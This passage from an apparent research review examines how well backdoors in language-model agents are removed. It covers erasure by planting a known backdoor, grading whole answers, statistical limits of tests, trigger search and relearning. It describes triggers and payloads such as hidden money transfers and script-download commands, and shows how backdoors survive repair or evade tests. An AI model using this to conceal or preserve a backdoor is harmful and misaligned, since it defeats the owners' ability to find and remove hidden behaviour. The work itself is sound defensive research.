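The 40 runs don't show how much the final step achieved by itself. Huang and colleagues note that these runs are skewed towards original backdoors that hadn't persisted after the planting step, so some were probably already inactive before the final step. In their wider set of experiments, they report that the final step erased almost all the original backdoors that had survived planting.

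Huang and colleagues also report no comparison with ordinary clean training for their backdoored agents. That comparison would help, because such training removed most of the backdoor from Zhan and colleagues' agents. For Locphylax and MB-Defense, clean fine-tuning alone usually did much worse than the full method, which is better evidence that the known backdoor helps.

The "follow task" objective lowered success on ordinary tasks by about four percentage points. Planting a backdoor can do far more damage if the learning rate is too high. At the paper's default rate, two of the seven backdoors tested left agents that solved only 0% to 4% of their ordinary tasks. At about a third of that rate, the agents solved 62% and 77%. An owner could at least notice this damage by testing the agent on ordinary tasks.

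### Several original backdoors

An attacker can install more than one backdoor. Huang and colleagues trained two to four into the same agent, then planted a known one, which erased only 28 of the 78 original backdoors (about 36%). Most of the additional survivors were rerouted or only partly preserved. When they then trained the known backdoor away with "follow task", the original's attack success rate fell below 5% in 19 of 21 cases.

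They also considered an owner who has discovered one of the attacker's triggers and trains that backdoor away without first planting one of their own. The table shows how many of the attacker's other backdoors fell below an ASR of 5% as a side effect.

| Backdoors in the agent | Agents | Other backdoors cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 of 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 18 of 18 |
| 4 | 3 | 30 of 36 |

The total is 52 of 60, or 87%. This agrees with Bouger and colleagues' finding that removing one backdoor can suppress others. Finding one trigger is therefore useful to a model's owner even if the attacker planted several. But the benefit depends on which trigger the owner finds. Removing the backdoor tied to internet addresses helped least, and in one agent a money-transfer backdoor triggered by French still worked every time afterwards.

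### Recognising a trigger without acting on it

Agents trained with the "refuse" objective announced the known trigger every time but almost never carried out its action, which shows that an agent can recognise a trigger and still behave well. In the rerouted cases, the agent also still announced the original trigger but had stopped carrying out the original action, even though it had not been trained to do this.

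Huang and colleagues also compared how eight pairs of backdoors changed the model internally. Within each pair, the 50,000 weights that each installation changed most overlapped by 0.2% to 9.4%, while the 50,000 neurons whose activity changed most overlapped by 66% to 80%. The backdoors thus seem to use many of the same neurons through mostly different changes to the weights.

This overlap doesn't explain which original backdoors disappeared when the known backdoor was planted. It averaged 72% for the three that were erased and 74% for the two that persisted. If sharing neurons were enough to cause erasure, the erased backdoors should have the higher overlap. Eight pairs are too few to rule out a connection, and Huang and colleagues call these results preliminary.

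For a closer look at one agent, they used the J-lens, short for Jacobian lens, from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues' *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). It estimates which words the model's internal state at a given layer makes more likely in its output:

token scores = U × J × h

Here h is the list of numbers that represents the text at that layer. J is a matrix that describes how small changes in h affect the last layer, averaged over many examples. U turns a last-layer representation into a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens roughly indicate what the layer contributes to the answer.

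The original backdoor in this agent transferred money when the user connected from certain internet addresses. Huang and colleagues applied the lens at the point where the agent's answer begins. In the poisoned agent, words related to the trigger dominated layers 24 to 35, the last third of the network. The researchers then planted a known backdoor triggered by formal language and trained it away. Afterward, the agent behaved normally when given the original trigger, and words from the normal answer dominated the final layers. But words related to the trigger still appeared among the ten highest-scoring tokens at intermediate layers.

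This suggests that the repair changed how the agent responded to the trigger without removing everything the agent had learned about it. The evidence is thin because it comes from a single agent. Before the repair, trigger-related words were also prominent for harmless addresses, right up to the final layer. The words that remain after the repair may therefore come from checking addresses in general rather than recognising this trigger. Running the repaired agent on harmless addresses would help distinguish these explanations.

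The lens setup may have made such traces easier to find. The researchers averaged J over 64 to 160 examples from the backdoor and repair data, whereas Gurnee and colleagues used about 1,000 ordinary pretraining texts. The agent had also learned to announce its triggers in words, which the lens could pick up. If a backdoor had no such phrase, the lens might miss its traces.

The lens also does not show whether the traces have any effect. Researchers could test this by removing or strengthening the traces in the internal state and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes. Testing whether the traces would help the backdoor return would require retraining experiments.

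## What repair leaves behind and how tests miss it

Huang and colleagues' repaired agent behaved normally, although words related to the old trigger still appeared at intermediate layers. Most repair studies don't look inside the model. They count how often the payload appears and treat a low count as success. But the count can also be low because the model now gives a different bad answer or the test was too small to catch a rare failure.

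### Grading the whole answer

The paper *Backdoor Attribution* judged some of its repairs by checking whether the answer contained one fixed sentence. A researcher who reproduced those experiments in 2026 graded the whole answers instead, and much of the apparent success disappeared.

The reproduction used Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with "Current year: 2024" as the trigger and the refusal "I am sorry. I can not help with that." as the payload. One repair switched off some attention heads, which carry information between different parts of a text. The other subtracted a "backdoor vector", a list of numbers representing the backdoor's typical effect, from the model's internal state at one layer. Neither repair involved continued training, so the results don't show how well clean fine-tuning works. The lesson about measurement still applies, because further training can also replace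 one bad answer with another.

After the researcher switched off 32 attention heads in Llama-2, the attack success rate (ASR) was about 99% when every refusal counted as a successful attack. Checking only for a fixed sentence gave about 65%, but this check missed 58 of the 256 answers, which contained a variation such as "We are sorry".

The researcher had another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, grade the answers as good, strange (suitable, but with a small typo or something irrelevant added), wrong or refused. The researcher also graded 280 answers by hand and reviewed those where the two grades differed. Based on this review, the model's accuracy was 95.4% and the researcher's was 96.1%.

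The grades feed into a measure called the behavioural attack success rate (BASR):

BASR = 1 − (share of good answers after repair) / (expected share of good answers)

The expected share is what the model would achieve if the trigger had no effect. For Llama-2 it was 65.63%, and the repaired model gave good answers to 30.47% of the triggered questions:

BASR = 1 − 30.47 / 65.63 = 53.6%

The backdoor vector reduced the BASR by about 46 points, from 100% before the repair. The fixed-sentence check had shown a 95% reduction.

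| Model | Reduction in ASR, fixed sentence | Good answers after repair | Expected good answers | Reduction in BASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 95% | 30.47% | 65.63% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 75% | 20.70% | 73.83% | 28% |

The last column is nearly the same as the recovery share, because the triggered models gave almost no good answers before the repair.

The two Llama-2 percentages seem to come from different layers. Subtracting the vector at layer 20 gave the lowest ASR, but 69.5% of the answers there were "Sorry. I can not help with that", which is the payload without its first two words. Layer 11 produced about ten times as many good answers, and the 46% appears to belong to that layer. If so, only about 3% of the answers at layer 20 were good, and the recovery share there was about 5%. An owner who chose the layer with the lowest ASR would therefore have restored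 very few good answers.

BASR compares only totals, so it can't show whether the model gets the same questions right as before. With 256 questions, the 30.47% figure also has a margin of error of about six points.

### When a test finds no attacks

Suppose a repaired agent faces 100 tasks that contain the trigger and never produces the payload. If its true rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^100, assuming the tasks are independent. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the test can't rule out at 95% confidence:

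(1 − p)^100 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 3%

For larger tests, the limit is close to 3 divided by the number of trials.

| Trials without a payload | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Zhan and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter agent had an attack success rate of 0% with an early trigger, but they tested it in only 100 situations. If the true rate were 3%, an attacker with 32 independent tries would succeed at least once about 62% of the time.

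Similar trials provide less information than the table suggests. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, found no payload in 1,000 tests of a repaired model and put the upper limit on the payload rate at 0.38%, slightly higher than the table's limit because they used a two-sided interval. But the 1,000 tests combined only 50 instructions with 20 endings. If the instruction largely determines whether the backdoor works, the test is closer to 50 independent trials, and the upper limit would be nearly 6%.

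To test whether the trigger's position also affects the result, Hu and colleagues put their rare string at random positions. After all the clean training, their 4-billion-parameter agents had an attack success rate of 12.5% within 32 tries, close to the 10.5% with the string in an attached message.

### When the tester doesn't know the trigger

These limits apply only if the test inputs contain the trigger. If the cinema chain doesn't know that the trigger is "marzipan", it could test its model on a million ordinary reviews without activating the backdoor. The test would measure false triggering but not the ASR for the attacker's trigger.

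Researchers can report an attack success rate (ASR) after repair because they know the trigger, usually from having planted the backdoor themselves. Bouger and colleagues studied eight backdoors, each triggered by three unusual words, and tested every trigger on 1,000 passages of text. They planted most of the backdoors themselves, and also used models whose developers had deliberately built in backdoors that switch the output language.

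In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed the one that switched it to French. But two backdoors that made the model write "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE" kept an average attack success rate near 100% when Bouger and colleagues removed other kinds of backdoors. An owner who knew only the German trigger could confirm that it had stopped working but would have no way to discover that the "Bob" trigger still worked.

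Removing a backdoor that the owner planted can be just as misleading. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) tests this repair on a model that finds documents for a search agent. The researchers' own backdoor reached a 100% success rate after they planted it and fell to 0% after they removed it, but the original backdoor persisted. They had adapted the method from image classification, so a version built for document search might work better.

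An owner could also search for the attacker's trigger. In 2026, Hughes, Xing and colleagues tried this on language models they had backdoored themselves. They argue that a defender must at least know what the attacker wants, because harmless associations can look just like backdoors.

Even with that knowledge, finding the trigger was difficult. GCG, a standard search method that uses the model's gradients to build text that produces a chosen behaviour, never recovered the planted trigger, while Hughes and colleagues' best method recovered it 42% of the time. GCG did find other strings that got the models to comply with harmful requests, and many random tokens had the same effect. In Qwen3-4B, the real trigger ranked around the middle of the strings they tried. An owner could therefore find one of these other strings and train the model to ignore it, while the attacker's trigger still works.

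A report from a user makes the search easier. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Patcher*, start from a single prompt that produced an unsafe answer. For each token in the prompt, they calculate

Sᵢ = ‖∂L/∂eᵢ‖

Here eᵢ is the list of numbers that represents token i, and L is the loss on the unsafe answer. A high score means a small change to eᵢ would strongly affect how likely that answer is. The method splits the tokens into two groups by score, treats the high-scoring group as the trigger, and trains the model to refuse harmful requests with or without it.

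If the high-scoring tokens are the real trigger, the owner can measure its attack success rate. But the unsafe answer may have been an ordinary failure of safety training, with no trigger involved. This approach also depends on someone noticing an attack, and the owner can't learn about other backdoors in the same model from a single report.

### How quickly the backdoor returns

A repaired model may still contain enough of the backdoor to relearn it quickly. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues tested this on repaired ResNet and DenseNet image classifiers. They trained them for five passes over 1,000 images, a small number of which had the trigger and the attacker's label.

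All the standard repairs tested brought the attack success rate (ASR) close to zero, but the backdoor soon returned with further training. For two of the best repairs, ASR recovered to about 82% and 85% on average. A classifier that had never had the backdoor kept a low ASR after the same training, so the repaired classifiers must have retained something that helped them relearn the backdoor.

One repair did last. When Min and colleagues trained a classifier on images with the real trigger and the correct labels, its average ASR rose only from 1.3% to 2.2% in one set of tests. A repair that used a reconstructed trigger was less durable. The researchers improved it by also using gradients from a model partway between the repaired and poisoned models, which pushed the repaired weights further from the poisoned ones. This kept average ASR below 5% in most of their tests, without knowledge of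 the real trigger.

They left language models for future work. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* reports one of the closest later tests, on an image-and-text model. The researchers' own repair slowed relearning, but the backdoor still returned as they added more poisoned samples.

Fu and Gao ran a relearning test on adapters for text-only models. Adapters are small sets of added weights that people share separately from the base model. Their backdoor made the model output a command that downloads and runs a script. Fu and Gao repaired the adapters by editing the weights, then trained the repaired models on five poisoned examples for up to four passes. The table gives the main results for Qwen2.5-0.5B, with ASR in percent. The loss measures how hard the poisoned examples were to learn in the first pass.

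| Starting model | ASR before | ASR after one pass | ASR after two passes | Loss in first pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean base model | 0 | 0 | 100 | 2.27 |
| Simple weight edit | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0.40 |
| Li and Kim's method, one round | 0 | 92–97 | 100 | 0.48–0.69 |
| Larger weight edit | 0 | 0 | 100 | 1.98 |
| Larger edit plus weights from a clean adapter | 0 | 0 | 25 | 2.65 |
| Adapter trained on 1,000 clean examples | 0 | 0 | 42 | 3.02 |

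The first row is essential because even the clean base model had a working backdoor after two passes. A study that reported only the ASR after two passes could wrongly conclude that an ordinary repair had left the backdoor behind. The difference after one pass is much better evidence, and it shows that the simple edit stopped the payload but left the model ready to relearn it almost immediately.

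In another experiment, Fu and Gao removed more and more of the trigger's effect on the adapter. After one pass of relearning, ASR was 100% when 58% of the effect remained, 42% when 23% remained, and zero when 12% remained. Relearning speed therefore seems a useful measure of how much of a backdoor is left.

An attack success rate (ASR) of zero doesn't show whether the model is still useful. The poisoned adapter with some of its weights randomly rotated also had an ASR of zero after one pass. An owner could pass this test by scrambling the adapter, which would presumably also destroy the useful things it had learned.

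Most of these figures come from only 12 test prompts, so a measured rate of zero is consistent with a true rate of up to 22%. On 50 prompts with three repeated runs, the repair that used clean weights had an attack success rate (ASR) of 43% after two passes, up from 25% in the smaller test. The larger edit alone also failed to slow relearning on another model, InternLM2.5-1.8B, where ASR returned to 100% after one pass.

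Slower relearning seems to have little practical benefit here, because an attacker who can get five poisoned examples into later training could backdoor even the clean model by the second pass. Relearning still matters as a sign that a repair was incomplete, and an incomplete repair may also fail in other ways. Min and colleagues reactivated backdoors in repaired image classifiers without changing the weights, using small changes to the images that raised ASR by an average of 66 points.

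None of this settles the question for clean fine-tuning. The adapters in the last row of the table appear to be clean replacements for the poisoned one, not repaired versions of it. Nobody seems to have published a relearning test that compares a language model repaired by clean fine-tuning with an unpoisoned one. It also seems that nobody has tested whether further clean training can bring the payload back after a successful repair. This is worth checking because Hu and colleagues showed that clean training can activate a dormant backdoor from pretraining.

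### Damage outside the trigger

Poisoning can also change how a model behaves when the trigger is absent. Hughes and colleagues compared backdoored models with models fine-tuned without poisoned examples. Average accuracy was nearly the same on three common tests of reasoning and general knowledge. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, the differences ranged from about −7.5 to +10 percentage points. Even without the trigger, the backdoored models were easier to trick into answering harmful requests.

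A repair can remove the payload and leave these changes in place. If poisoning lowered a model's TruthfulQA score by 7 points and the repair didn't change the score, comparing the model before and after the repair would show no loss. Detecting the damage requires comparing the repaired model with a benign model that had the same ordinary fine-tuning. Hughes and colleagues consider their backdoors crude enough that developers might reject the models, so a more careful attacker might cause less damage.

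Repair can do further damage. Fu and Gao's simple edit removes a direction that dominates the adapter's output, whether or not that direction belongs to a backdoor. When they applied it to a clean adapter that had learned to give short answers, the average answer grew from 56 to 119 characters, most of the way back to the base model's 141. When they edited only the early layers of a poisoned model, the attack success rate rose from 60% to 71%. Partial edits like this also raised false triggering from 8% to 67%.

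Gao and colleagues try to limit such damage during the repair with two penalties, one for changing the model's answers to ordinary prompts and another for changing its responses to harmful requests without the trigger. The second is meant to preserve whatever resistance the model already had to other attacks on its safety training.

### What a convincing repair study would report

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences. They found that researchers almost never tested an attacker who knew about the defence and often reported too little about the defence's effect on clean models. Their own experiments were on image classifiers, but the same gaps appear in work on language models. A convincing study of a repaired language model would report:

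- **Whole answers to triggered inputs.** The study should give the shares of correct answers, payloads and other bad answers for the benign, poisoned and repaired models. For agents, it should count any harmful action, because the old trigger may now set off a different one.
- **The size of the test.** This includes the number of different prompts, the number of tries on each and an upper limit on the remaining ASR. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 independent trials without a payload.
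- **A plain-training control.** Bouger and colleagues trained one copy of their model on clean text for the same number of steps as the others. All eight backdoors survived in that copy, so ordinary forgetting couldn't explain the repairs.
- **Behaviour without the trigger.** Clean accuracy, false triggering and a range of unrelated abilities should all be compared with a benign model. It would also help to apply the repair to a benign model and measure what it loses.
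- **Relearning.** The repaired and benign models should receive the same few poisoned examples, with ASR measured after every pass. A separate copy of the repaired model should receive only clean training.
- **An informed attacker.** Someone who knows how the repair works should try to build a backdoor that survives it.

The researchers doing the repair should also not know the trigger. One team could plant backdoors in some models, leave others clean, and give them all to a second team to repair. The first team would then test the returned models with the real triggers.
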